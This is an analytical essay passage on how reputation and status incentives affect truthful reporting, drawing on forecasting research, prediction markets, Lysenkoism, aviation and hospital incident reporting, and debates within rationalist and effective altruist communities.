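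## Evidence from forecasting and betting

Forecasting shows what people say when others can check how accurate they were. If someone predicts that a government will fall by Christmas, she and her audience will know by then whether she was right, whereas a philosopher can defend a position for forty years without any event proving her wrong.

### What a score rewards

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

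If she really believes 70 per cent and says so, her expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she plays safe and says 50 per cent, she scores 0.25 whatever happens. If she says 90 per cent to sound decisive, she also expects 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

She can't change the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is zero only if she reports what she believes.

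Small distortions cost very little, though. Saying 75 per cent instead of 70 adds only 0.0025. Suppose that her audience likes high forecasts, so that each percentage point she adds earns 0.01 units of approval, and that each unit of Brier score costs her *K* units of status. She then does best to report

*r* = *p* + 1/(2*K*).

When she believes 70 per cent, she says 80 with *K* = 5 and 71 with *K* = 50. Scoring limits how far she shifts her forecast to be popular, but she still shifts it somewhat as long as the audience cares about anything besides the score.

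### Trying to look well informed

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how forecasters may shade their forecasts even for an audience that only wants to know who is good at forecasting. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent next year. One economist's own research points to 6 per cent, and she trusts it exactly as much as the common expectation, so her honest forecast is 4 per cent.

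If her listeners assume she is honest, they can work out from her forecast of 4 that her research indicated 6. Next year they will judge her research by comparing that 6 with actual growth. She expects growth of about 4, so she expects her research to look poor. She would rather they thought it had indicated 4, and she can make them think so by forecasting 3. Wanting to look well informed therefore gives her a reason to move her forecast towards what everyone already expected.

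The trick fails once listeners see through it, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that even then the forecaster will never reveal everything she knows. She may say only whether growth will be above or below expectations. If the common expectation and her research are each typically off by about 2 percentage points, listeners who hear "above" will expect growth of about 3.1 per cent, whether her research indicated 2.5 or 6.

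A contest with a single prize for the most accurate forecast has the opposite effect. Most competitors forecast close to 2, so anyone who wins with a number near 2 shares the prize with many others. If the economist forecasts slightly above her honest 4, she barely reduces her chance of being right and faces fewer rivals. With many competitors like her, she forecasts about 4.5. Mann's scheme of paying less for popular answers relies on the same motive. Listeners who know the rules can correct for the exaggeration, but they can't recover details that a vague forecaster never gave.

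Ottaviani and Sørensen note that forecasters would be honest if the audience committed in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. But audiences find it easier to remember who came first. A ranking based on a few dramatic calls rewards exaggeration much more than one based on a long record. If a group of forecasters all believe that each of five unrelated events is 80 per cent likely, and one says 100 per cent every time while the rest say 80 per cent, she beats them all if every event happens, which has a 33 per cent chance. Over 100 such events, she would beat them only if fewer than ten failed to happen, and the chance of that is about 0.2 per cent.

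*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed them to be honest. Outside the laboratory, the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review mostly find that stock analysts exaggerate. That fits the contest theory, but it also fits a version of the reputation theory in which forecasters know how good they are and want to show it. Real forecasters probably care about both reputation and winning, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2015) combines the two motives in one model.

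### Economists and stock analysts

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The data came from *Business Week*'s year-end surveys of 118 economists between 1971 and 1992 (*The Numbers Game*, University of Chicago Magazine, 1996). Their forecasts of economic growth strayed from the average forecast by an extra 0.22 percentage points for every ten years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3 per cent.

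Lamont found that some economists' predictions moved further from the average forecast over their careers. The change was largest among 11 people who founded firms under their own names and small among economists who stayed with one employer. The average forecast is usually more accurate than any one economist's, so someone who wanted only accuracy would have stayed close to it. Lamont thinks the founders wanted publicity, and that a good prediction helps a forecaster's reputation more than a bad one hurts it. However, the sample is small, and economists who start firms may be unusually bold to begin with.

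*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 1997) contradicts Lamont's results. The survey does not disclose who made which forecast. The difference could support Lamont's explanation, because an anonymous forecaster wins no publicity. But Ottaviani and Sørensen read Stark's results as showing that anonymous forecasters face similar incentives.

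Employers can also reward something other than accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 stock analysts at some 600 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They compared the analysts' earnings forecasts with their later moves between prestigious houses, such as Goldman Sachs, and less prestigious ones. In an average year, 2.7 per cent of analysts moved up to a prestigious house and 7.8 per cent moved down from one.

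| Analyst's past forecasts | Change in chance of moving up | Change in chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | +41% | −32% (uncertain) |
| Least accurate tenth | −52% | +62% |
| Most optimistic tenth | +90% | −38% |
| Most pessimistic tenth | −6% (uncertain) | +10% (uncertain) |

Among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones did better. Hong and Kubik think brokerage houses valued optimists because they helped to sell shares and win banking business. Accuracy mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 and for analysts who covered companies whose shares their house had helped to issue. Optimistic analysts may also have been better at other parts of the job, since they had to write persuasive reports to support hopeful forecasts.

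These brokerage houses could check their analysts' forecasts within months, and they favoured accurate analysts. But they also had commercial reasons to favour optimism. Even when accuracy is easy to check, it need not be the main source of status if the people who confer status also want something else.

### Famous experts

Tetlock, whose accountability research showed that people tailor their views to a known audience, also spent two decades scoring predictions by 284 political experts. According to a summary of his 2005 book on the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, published by Marquette Law School, the experts on average did barely better than random guessing. Doctorates, experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. Fame was the only consistent predictor of accuracy, and the more famous experts did worse.

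Part of the explanation may be that the media prefer confident people. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock said that experts who want media attention should not be diffident. He divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. In *The Guessing Game* (WNYC Studios), he said that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most spectacular correct predictions but were less accurate on average than foxes.

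Forecasters can be both well known and inaccurate because people remember their successes. If 100 hedgehogs each give a different country a 90 per cent chance of a crash when the real chance is 10 per cent, about ten of them will seem to have foreseen a disaster that almost nobody else expected. The hedgehogs' average Brier score, where lower is better, will be about 0.73, compared with 0.09 for a fox who said 10 per cent each time. A television producer who invites those ten will be choosing guests from the much less accurate group.

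The correlation doesn't show whether confident people become famous or fame makes people overconfident. It is also weak evidence about what public scoring would do. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so nobody could gain or lose status from the scores.

In *Who Are Macro Experts?*, Hanson complains that after Tetlock's book, the field of foreign policy did not start tracking forecasts or even try to identify the book's best forecasters. He thinks people cite prestigious experts to gain status by association, and would lose status by citing someone more accurate but less prestigious. Tetlock's promise of anonymity to his forecasters is a simpler reason why nobody sought out the best ones, but it doesn't explain why the field did not start tracking forecasts itself.

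### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, started a tournament that scored five university-based teams on their forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to run, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

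The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The researchers also took the 60 best forecasters from the first year, about the top 2 per cent, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of their own. The table gives average scores for forecasts made midway through the period when a question was open, during the second year. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which always forecasting 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

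| Forecasters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and that working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about another 10. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the project's advantage over the other research programmes. Better ways of combining forecasts added 35 per cent compared with a simple average. These figures use different comparisons, so they can't be added together.

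The evidence is strongest for the effects of training and teams because the researchers assigned people to them at random. But team members also learned how to keep standards of evidence high and criticise one another constructively, so the team effect does not come purely from working together. They may have done better partly because the researchers had given them a norm, as Postmes and colleagues did with their groups.

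The superforecasters were selected for having forecast well and then given talented colleagues and a flattering title, so their scores reflect both the selection and what followed. They updated their forecasts much more often, making 7.8 per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average, as it should have if their first-year success had been mostly luck, so they must have had some skill. But the comparison can't show how much the title or the colleagues added.

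The project cannot show whether public scores made anyone more accurate, because every group had a leaderboard of its most accurate tenth. This is the most important question about Henderson's claim about norms that the project did not test. Pay did not depend on accuracy, yet in the second year volunteers answered an average of 65 questions when they needed only 25 to be paid. They may have wanted to climb the leaderboard or enjoyed the questions.

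The leaderboards do not seem to have caused the extreme exaggeration that a single-prize contest can. Forecasters were somewhat overconfident, especially when they said 100 per cent, but their probabilities mostly matched how often events happened. The large number of questions probably helped, because a single question can rank worse forecasters above better ones. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. A Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coastguard officer on 11 December, and the trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone, although the teams were better forecasters overall.

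### What a bet reveals

A community that can't run a tournament can still expect its members to bet on what they say. Suppose a ticket costs £4 and pays £10 if the new stadium in the councillor's town makes a profit. Someone who cares only about money should buy it if she thinks the chance of a profit is above 40 per cent. If she tells everyone that the stadium is certain to make money but won't buy a ticket, listeners have some reason to doubt her, though only a weak one, because she may dislike gambling, be short of cash or suspect that the seller knows more than she does.

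A small stake, like a small payment for correct survey answers, may not stop her from using the bet to show support. If she thinks the chance is 25 per cent, she expects to lose £1.50 on the ticket, but she may gladly pay that to be seen supporting the town. A bet is most informative about a person's beliefs when the stake is large for that person, or when nobody who matters to them is watching.

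On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet against one another on whether an event will happen. A contract typically pays a dollar if it does, so a price of 62 cents suggests a chance of about 62 per cent. The two companies argue that people are more truthful with money at stake, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026). A trader can also profit from an unpopular truth without telling anyone she believes it, so markets can reward accuracy without changing what brings status in her community.

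Hanson has long proposed using markets to reward researchers. Instead of choosing whom to give a grant, a funder would subsidise a market on the question it wanted answered. Under a rule that Hanson devised, anyone may change the market's current probability. If a researcher moves it from *x* to *y* and the event happens, she receives

*b* × ln(*y*/*x*),

where the funder chooses *b*. If the event doesn't happen, she receives *b* × ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*)), which is a loss if she raised the probability.

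With *b* at £1,000, a researcher whose evidence justifies moving the probability from 50 to 80 per cent gains £470 if the event happens and loses £916 if it doesn't. On average she makes £193. A colleague who later reaches the same conclusion finds the market already at 80 per cent and has nothing to gain. The reward therefore goes to the first person to correct the prevailing view, much like credit for a discovery, and repeating a popular answer earns nothing. If the market starts at 50 per cent, the funder can lose at most £693.

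Under the scheme, a researcher has a reason to hide her evidence until she has traded on it, and she needs enough money to cover a loss. Hanson also doubts that people who cite experts for their prestige would take a market's odds seriously.

### Accuracy and manipulation in recent markets

The evidence from elections is mixed. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets were more accurate than every poll-based model in the last national presidential race. Markets on individual House districts did worse. They ran for only six days on Kalshi and attracted too little money to make gathering information worth a trader's time. Someone who bet on Kalshi using the polling site FiveThirtyEight's forecast of which party would control the House would have made 32 cents for every dollar staked.

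More trading does not guarantee more accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. By their measure, 78 per cent of Kalshi's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 67 per cent of Polymarket's. PredictIt, which was much smaller and limited how much each person could bet, did better than both. Polymarket was the most widely cited exchange and the least accurate. Tetlock similarly found that famous experts made less accurate forecasts than lesser-known ones. But the exchanges did not all offer the same contracts, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap.

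*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades, found that prices in political markets stay too close to 50 cents. Political contracts priced at 70 cents therefore tend to pay out more than 70 per cent of the time.

After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both reported that the market favourite had won 98 per cent of races, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). Most races are easy to call, which makes this figure less impressive. If 450 of 500 seats were safe, someone who called those correctly and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 95 per cent. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), compared the markets with forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets did no better than these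 forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when the polls were getting old.

Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal had pointed to surprises for the markets earlier that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. A handful of upsets is weak evidence for or against the markets' accuracy, since events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five.

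Traders can also try to change the outcome instead of predicting it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied Polymarket bets on cryptocurrency prices. If a bet depends on whether bitcoin is above a certain price at a particular moment, a trader with a large enough stake can buy or sell bitcoin to push it across that threshold. The study found that manipulators took money from other traders and made the price of the underlying currency less informative. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that manipulation need not make market prices less accurate. In July 2026, Polymarket announced a change to how it settles such bets. Hanson's scheme would face a similar danger if a researcher could bet on the result of a study she was running.

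People may also want to move a price because others will see it. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites announcements that CNN, CNBC and Fox have all made agreements with Kalshi. A campaign might be willing to lose money on a bet that made its candidate look like the favourite on television.

### Claims that nobody can score

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and each had an answer that everyone could agree on. Many claims that raise or lower people's status have neither feature. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance. A pundit whose prediction fails can also say that it nearly came true, or that it still will.

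People can sometimes turn part of a dispute into a testable question. For example, psychologists disagree about how well tests of unconscious racial bias predict behaviour, so Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell proposed that the two camps design studies together and stake their reputations in advance on how large the effects would be. Such studies could show how well the tests predict behaviour, but not whether a law that relies on them is fair.

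On unscored questions, a community has to hope that people who are accurate on scored ones are also accurate. Skill carries over from one scored question to another. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that differences between 743 of the tournament's forecasters were surprisingly consistent over two years. *SSC Journal Club* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a study in which experts and non-experts predicted the results of an experiment. Non-experts who did well on the first half of the predictions did as well as experts on the second half.

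That is good evidence of a forecaster's ability, but her incentive to be honest may not carry over to questions that will never be settled. She could still say whatever pleases her friends about those, and an excellent record might make them more likely to believe her. In the earlier formula, the incentive weakens quickly as scoring becomes less likely. With *K* = 5, she turned a belief of 70 per cent into a report of 80. If she knows that only one claim in five will be scored, but not which one, *K* is in effect 1 and her best report is 100 per cent. If she knows that a particular claim will never be scored, only her conscience keeps her from exaggerating.

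Tetlock and colleagues speculate that people who join tournaments will learn to make more careful claims in polarised debates. Researchers could test this by telling forecasters that only some questions will count towards a public ranking, then privately scoring all of them. If the forecasters were equally accurate on both kinds of question, they would have acquired a habit of accuracy. If they drifted towards the popular answer on the unranked questions, the ranking would have made them careful only where it applied.

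## Case studies of communities that try to reward truth

A public ranking covers only the questions on its list. Some communities try to reward accuracy in everything their members say, while others have made accuracy dangerous. Useful questions to ask about each community are who awards status, how errors are discovered, what dissenters risk, and whether members can leave.

| Community | Who awards status | How errors come to light | What a dissenter risks | Can members leave? |
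|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biologists in 1948 | Party leaders | Experiments and harvests, which officials can explain away | Job, freedom, sometimes life | Only by giving up biology or moving to another field |
| American aviation staff | Employers and colleagues | Confidential reports and accidents | Little from a confidential report, more from complaining to a manager | Yes, but one regulator licenses them all |
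| Hospital staff | Senior staff and managers | Staff reports and harm to patients | Blame, and sometimes promotion | Usually, by changing wards or hospitals |
| Rationalists and effective altruists | Other members and funders | Argument, forecasts and outside events | Popularity, invitations, sometimes grants | Yes, though some have jobs and friends inside |

People write about these cases because they ended in disaster, because others copied them, or because their members write a lot about themselves, so they aren't a random sample. They also seldom have a comparison group, which makes them better evidence of how an arrangement can work than of how often it does.

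### Soviet biology under Lysenko

In the 1920s the Soviet Union had some of the world's leading geneticists. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, trace how these geneticists lost their standing to Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a peasant family. Stalin's forced collectivisation of farms had led to hunger, and officials wanted quick results. Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring, which he said would greatly increase yields. In 1929 several specialists called the technique promising but advised thorough testing. The government ignored their advice and ordered its immediate use in 1931. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce new crop varieties, and Lysenko promised to do it in two or three.

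By 1935 the technique had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Anyone could see this within a few years, so slow feedback does not explain how Lysenko kept his standing. He blamed the failure on enemies, and this appealed to Stalin, who had already begun his terror. Lysenko became president of the country's agricultural academy in 1938. The regime shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. In 1940 it arrested the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, a former president of the academy, who starved to death in prison.

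On 31 July 1948 Lysenko opened a week-long session of the academy with a speech attacking genetics before about 700 people. Stalin had reviewed the speech. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four recanted later. The party expelled the eighth, Joseph Rapoport, who did not recant.

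Rapoport had told the session that biologists were close to understanding what genes are, and five years later James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. The earlier calculation about unpopular truths depended on the chance of vindication and the reward for it. Rapoport was soon publicly vindicated, but it took him ten years to get back into science because the people who controlled Soviet careers did not have to reward him for being right.

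Many of those who praised Lysenko were hiding their real views. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat, but he told the session that his work followed Lysenko's school. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, publicly accepted Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." His compromise let him protect some of his staff, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

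The Lysenko case is strong evidence that people will change what they say under threat of prison or execution, but those threats are much worse than a loss of status. It is weaker evidence that people change what they believe. Established scientists like Sergei Vavilov kept their private views. Some students may have sincerely believed Lysenko's biology, but that could be because nobody taught them anything else.

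Party officials also planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because nuclear research mattered to the military. Hanson would expect rulers who needed a bomb to want accurate physicists. But they also needed grain, and famines that killed about 6 million people in the early 1930s and 2 million after the war did not make them insist on accurate biology. Perhaps it mattered that everyone can see whether a bomb works, whereas officials can blame a bad harvest on drought or sabotage.

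Physicists' greater security later helped the geneticists. In 1955, several leading physicists were among more than 300 scientists who signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance, and physics institutes began to set up genetics laboratories the following year. Outsiders can criticize a group more safely than its members can because their careers don't depend on it.

In East Germany, the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe found a safer way to dissent. According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, he said that Lysenko was bound to be right but that the rest of the world needed more facts to be convinced. Stubbe and his colleagues then repeated the experiments under careful controls, and the results consistently contradicted Lysenko. Loury's listeners treat a critic's words as a sign of disloyalty, but Stubbe's words gave no such sign because he challenged Lysenko only through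 experimental results. He also had advantages that Soviet geneticists lacked. The border with the West was still porous, and the East German authorities were themselves unconvinced by Lysenko.

Lysenko lost government support when Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, but his followers kept many senior posts. The official who had chaired the 1948 session was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Gordin's *Lysenko unemployed* also argues against telling the story as a simple rise and fall. People who owe their positions to a false theory can keep control of appointments long after the theory loses official support.

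### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

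The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started an incident-reporting scheme in 1975. Six months later it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and the airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports. NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001) recounts that the FAA recognised the problem and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme instead.

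The new scheme opened in April 1976. Analysts remove everything that could identify the person who sent a report, and then destroy the original. Pilots also receive limited immunity, on conditions that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly;
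- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years; and
- she sent her report within ten days.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Comparing its scheme with the FAA's failed one is unusually useful, because the same people were flying in the same system less than a year apart. But NASA's scheme combined a neutral recipient with strong immunity, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Immunity cannot be the only motive for reporting today, since about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA.

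The scheme reduces what people lose by telling an unwelcome truth (*c* in the earlier calculation). It does not give truthful people more status, because nobody knows who they are. Reducing the loss is enough here because pilots already have a strong reason to want others to avoid their mistakes. The scheme might achieve less in a community whose members had nothing to gain from one another's accuracy.

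NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. The reports did contribute to specific changes, such as the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. But NASA can only pass on warnings for others to act on.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that safety data had shown repeated close encounters nearby and that the FAA did not act in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the board heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The FAA had faced a similar problem half a century earlier, when it learned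 that pilots would not report to it.

### Why more reported errors need not mean more errors

Managers who worry that reports will make them look bad assume that more reports mean more problems. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the best-run teams to make the fewest errors, but the units whose staff rated their teams and managers most highly tended to have more recorded errors. An interviewer who did not know the error rates found that staff in those units talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson concluded that they were probably revealing more of their errors rather than making more. She later used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated.

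With only eight units, other differences between them could have produced the pattern, but the arithmetic behind her explanation is sound. If Ward A makes 100 errors a year and reports 10 per cent of them, while Ward B makes 60 and reports half, Ward A records 10 errors and Ward B records 30. A hospital that rewarded low counts would praise Ward A, the more dangerous ward. Ward B could get its count down to nine without preventing any errors, by reporting only 15 per cent of them.

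In aviation, too, the number of reports doesn't show how dangerous flying is. Monthly reports to NASA grew about 22-fold, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but that does not show that each flight had become safer.

To tell whether errors have become more common or staff are just reporting them more often, a hospital needs a measure that staff do not control. Outsiders can check a sample of patients' records, or the hospital can count deaths and serious injuries, which are harder to hide than near misses. If reports of near misses rise while serious harm falls, staff are probably reporting a larger share of near misses. If both rise, care may well have got worse.

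*Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that existing incident reporting systems improve patient safety. Preventable harm is still common. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found preventable harm in 7 per cent of stays. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* also raises a problem that pilots who report anonymously rarely face. If investigators promise to keep what staff tell them confidential, an injured patient may never learn the whole truth about what happened.

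### Communities that say they reward accuracy

The rationalists of LessWrong and the effective altruists try more directly to do what Henderson describes. Effective altruists, many of whom are also rationalists, try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Both groups say people should judge one another by how well they reason and how accurate they are, which is close to Simler's remedy for crony beliefs.

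Their forums have several features meant to support this norm. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Posts with more karma stay on the front page longer. Votes from members with a lot of karma count for more, so people who have pleased the community before have more say over what it rewards next.

Readers usually give karma, like approval on other social media, long before anyone can tell whether a post was right. A reader may vote for a post because it is rigorous, because she agrees with it or because it helps her side. One effective altruist checked 20 high-karma posts and guessed that about 30 per cent of such posts had serious flaws in their reasoning, but because the sample was so small, he thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

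The mix of opinions in a community affects which posts earn the most karma. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that readers upvote a well-argued post 60 per cent of the time if they agree with it and 30 per cent if they don't, and a badly argued post 40 per cent of the time if they agree and 5 per cent if they don't. If 80 per cent of readers hold the popular view, 36 per cent of all readers upvote a good post against it and 33 per cent upvote a bad post in favour. If 90 per cent hold the popular view, the good post gets 33 per cent and the bad one 36.5 per cent. The bad post wins in the more uniform community even though readers there respect good arguments just as much.

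Both forums now let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. In one heated discussion, a comment had 26 karma although ten people had voted to disagree with it and only nine to agree. So members sometimes reward a statement they think is wrong. But the separate vote measures agreement, not accuracy, and many readers probably cast both votes the same way.

Many writers also state at the top of a post how confident they are, sometimes as a probability, and some offer bets on their claims or link to a prediction market on them. These practices come closer to rewarding accuracy, for the reasons that applied to forecasters, if someone later checks whether the claims were right.

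Effective altruist organisations have twice offered prizes of at least $10,000 for the best criticism of their work. Prizes give critics a reason to speak, but the judges belong to the community and choose what counts as good criticism. A sympathetic member admits that some of the harshest criticism to become popular came from well-known insiders, and that it would probably have been less welcome from somebody less famous. Even a community that invites criticism can miss a serious problem. Most effective altruists did not learn that Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their biggest donors, had committed fraud until after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

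### Disputes about candour and welcome

Members agree that truth matters but disagree about how to treat people while looking for it. In *Tensions in Truthseeking*, a LessWrong post, Raymond Arnold distinguishes people who value truth for its own sake from those who value it because mistakes get in the way of their other goals. Arnold is in the second group but has come to think that a community that never compromises on truth would be rare and valuable. He also says it is scary to notice himself starting to believe whatever would hide his doubts from his peers.

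Arnold says that many rationalists have learned to value rudeness as a defence against this pressure. He thinks that rude criticism is better than none but that it discourages people from sharing other truths. He quotes Robby Bensinger, who finds that a "sharp culture" makes people more open about anger and disagreement but less open about weakness, fear and loneliness. People under attack also tend to defend their positions more stubbornly. Arnold suggests that critics should offer alternatives and show that they have understood the other person's aims. This takes effort, so it is some evidence that the critic wants the project to succeed.

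*Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* argues that caring less about politeness helps people find the truth. Its example is the physicist Richard Feynman, whom Niels Bohr valued because Feynman worried about the physics and not about offending Bohr. A reader replied that courtesy had helped found modern science. Among the gentlemen of the early Royal Society, calling a man a liar could lead to a duel, so they learned to make cautious claims and to disagree carefully.

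Both sides may be right about different people. Bohr was already eminent and could hear that his idea was lousy without losing his standing in physics. A newcomer who gets the same response in public may not post again. Blunt criticism therefore does the least harm when the target's standing is secure or when the critic delivers it in private.

In 2024 effective altruists argued over whom to welcome, after Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley, California, had guests whom critics accused of racism. Some said that associating with these guests would drive away kind and able people whom the movement needed. Others replied that a community that worries about its image will also avoid true ideas that sound strange, as concern for wild animals once did. Critics answered that those ideas had lost the movement little support, and that racism contradicts the equal concern for everyone on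 which the movement rests. One critic would have tolerated a careful talk on a sensitive subject by a considerate speaker, and objected mainly to people with a history of racism.

A community that bars a guest loses whatever he knows, and one that invites him loses what people who stay away because of him would have said. The second loss is harder to notice because those people seldom explain their absence. The people in the dispute had measured neither loss, so they could not settle their disagreement by appealing to truth.

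Members also disagree about how candid to be with outsiders. *Appeal to Consequence, Value Tensions, And Robust Organizations* accepts that lying or withholding information to achieve a goal is almost never worth the damage to norms of honesty, but finds some cases less clear. An essay that circulated among effective altruists in 2026 more firmly urges public intellectuals to say what they really believe. It cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who warned her family about COVID-19 before she warned her readers, and later said she regretted the delay. It also cites the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who said in 2022 that his first book had not fully represented what he and his colleagues thought, partly because the publisher disliked the material on animals.

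The essayist does not accuse either of lying, but readers can form a false idea of what a writer thinks even when every sentence is true. The essayist proposes that writers say when they are leaving out their more speculative views. That takes only a sentence, but it invites readers to ask what those views are, which the writer may have been trying to avoid.

A few chosen examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a community's norms of candour have limited effect outside it. Both writers belonged to or were close to a community that prizes candour, yet they held back when addressing outsiders. Loury pointed out that a speaker with several audiences has to worry about the harshest one.

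### When two communities both trust their own norms

In *Two Types of Beliefs*, the economist Kling objects to Simler's remedy. He imagines one economist at Yale and another at George Mason University, each sure that their own department rewards sound beliefs. If they still disagree, their confidence in their departments does not help settle who is right.

Suppose that each department is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, each has a 50 per cent chance of being right, so an economist who learns of the disagreement should lower her confidence from 70 to 50 per cent. But if each department thinks that it is right 80 per cent of the time and the other only 60, each will conclude that it has a 73 per cent chance of being right when they disagree. These estimates can't both be correct, because the two chances must add up to 100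 per cent.

Kling expects Simler to answer that communities should reward people with low confidence, and asks what to do if neither department does so. Low confidence would be a poor thing to reward, because a forecaster who has good reason to be 90 per cent sure gives listeners less information if she says 60. It would be better for the two departments to compare their records on questions where they disagree and events will settle the answer. This would not resolve disagreements about values or untestable matters, but it would give outsiders an independent reason to trust one department's norms.

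### When truth-seeking becomes a badge

Following a truth norm can also become a way to show off. *The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, a LessWrong post, argues that society gains from accurate thinking while individuals gain more from beliefs that make them happy or accepted. A commenter asked readers who thought they were exceptions whether accuracy was just "another kind of esteem you hope to acquire". If so, they might only be telling themselves that they were choosing accuracy. Another commenter suggested that members admired traits they already had, such as a willingness to state painful facts, and overlooked how those traits could harm others.

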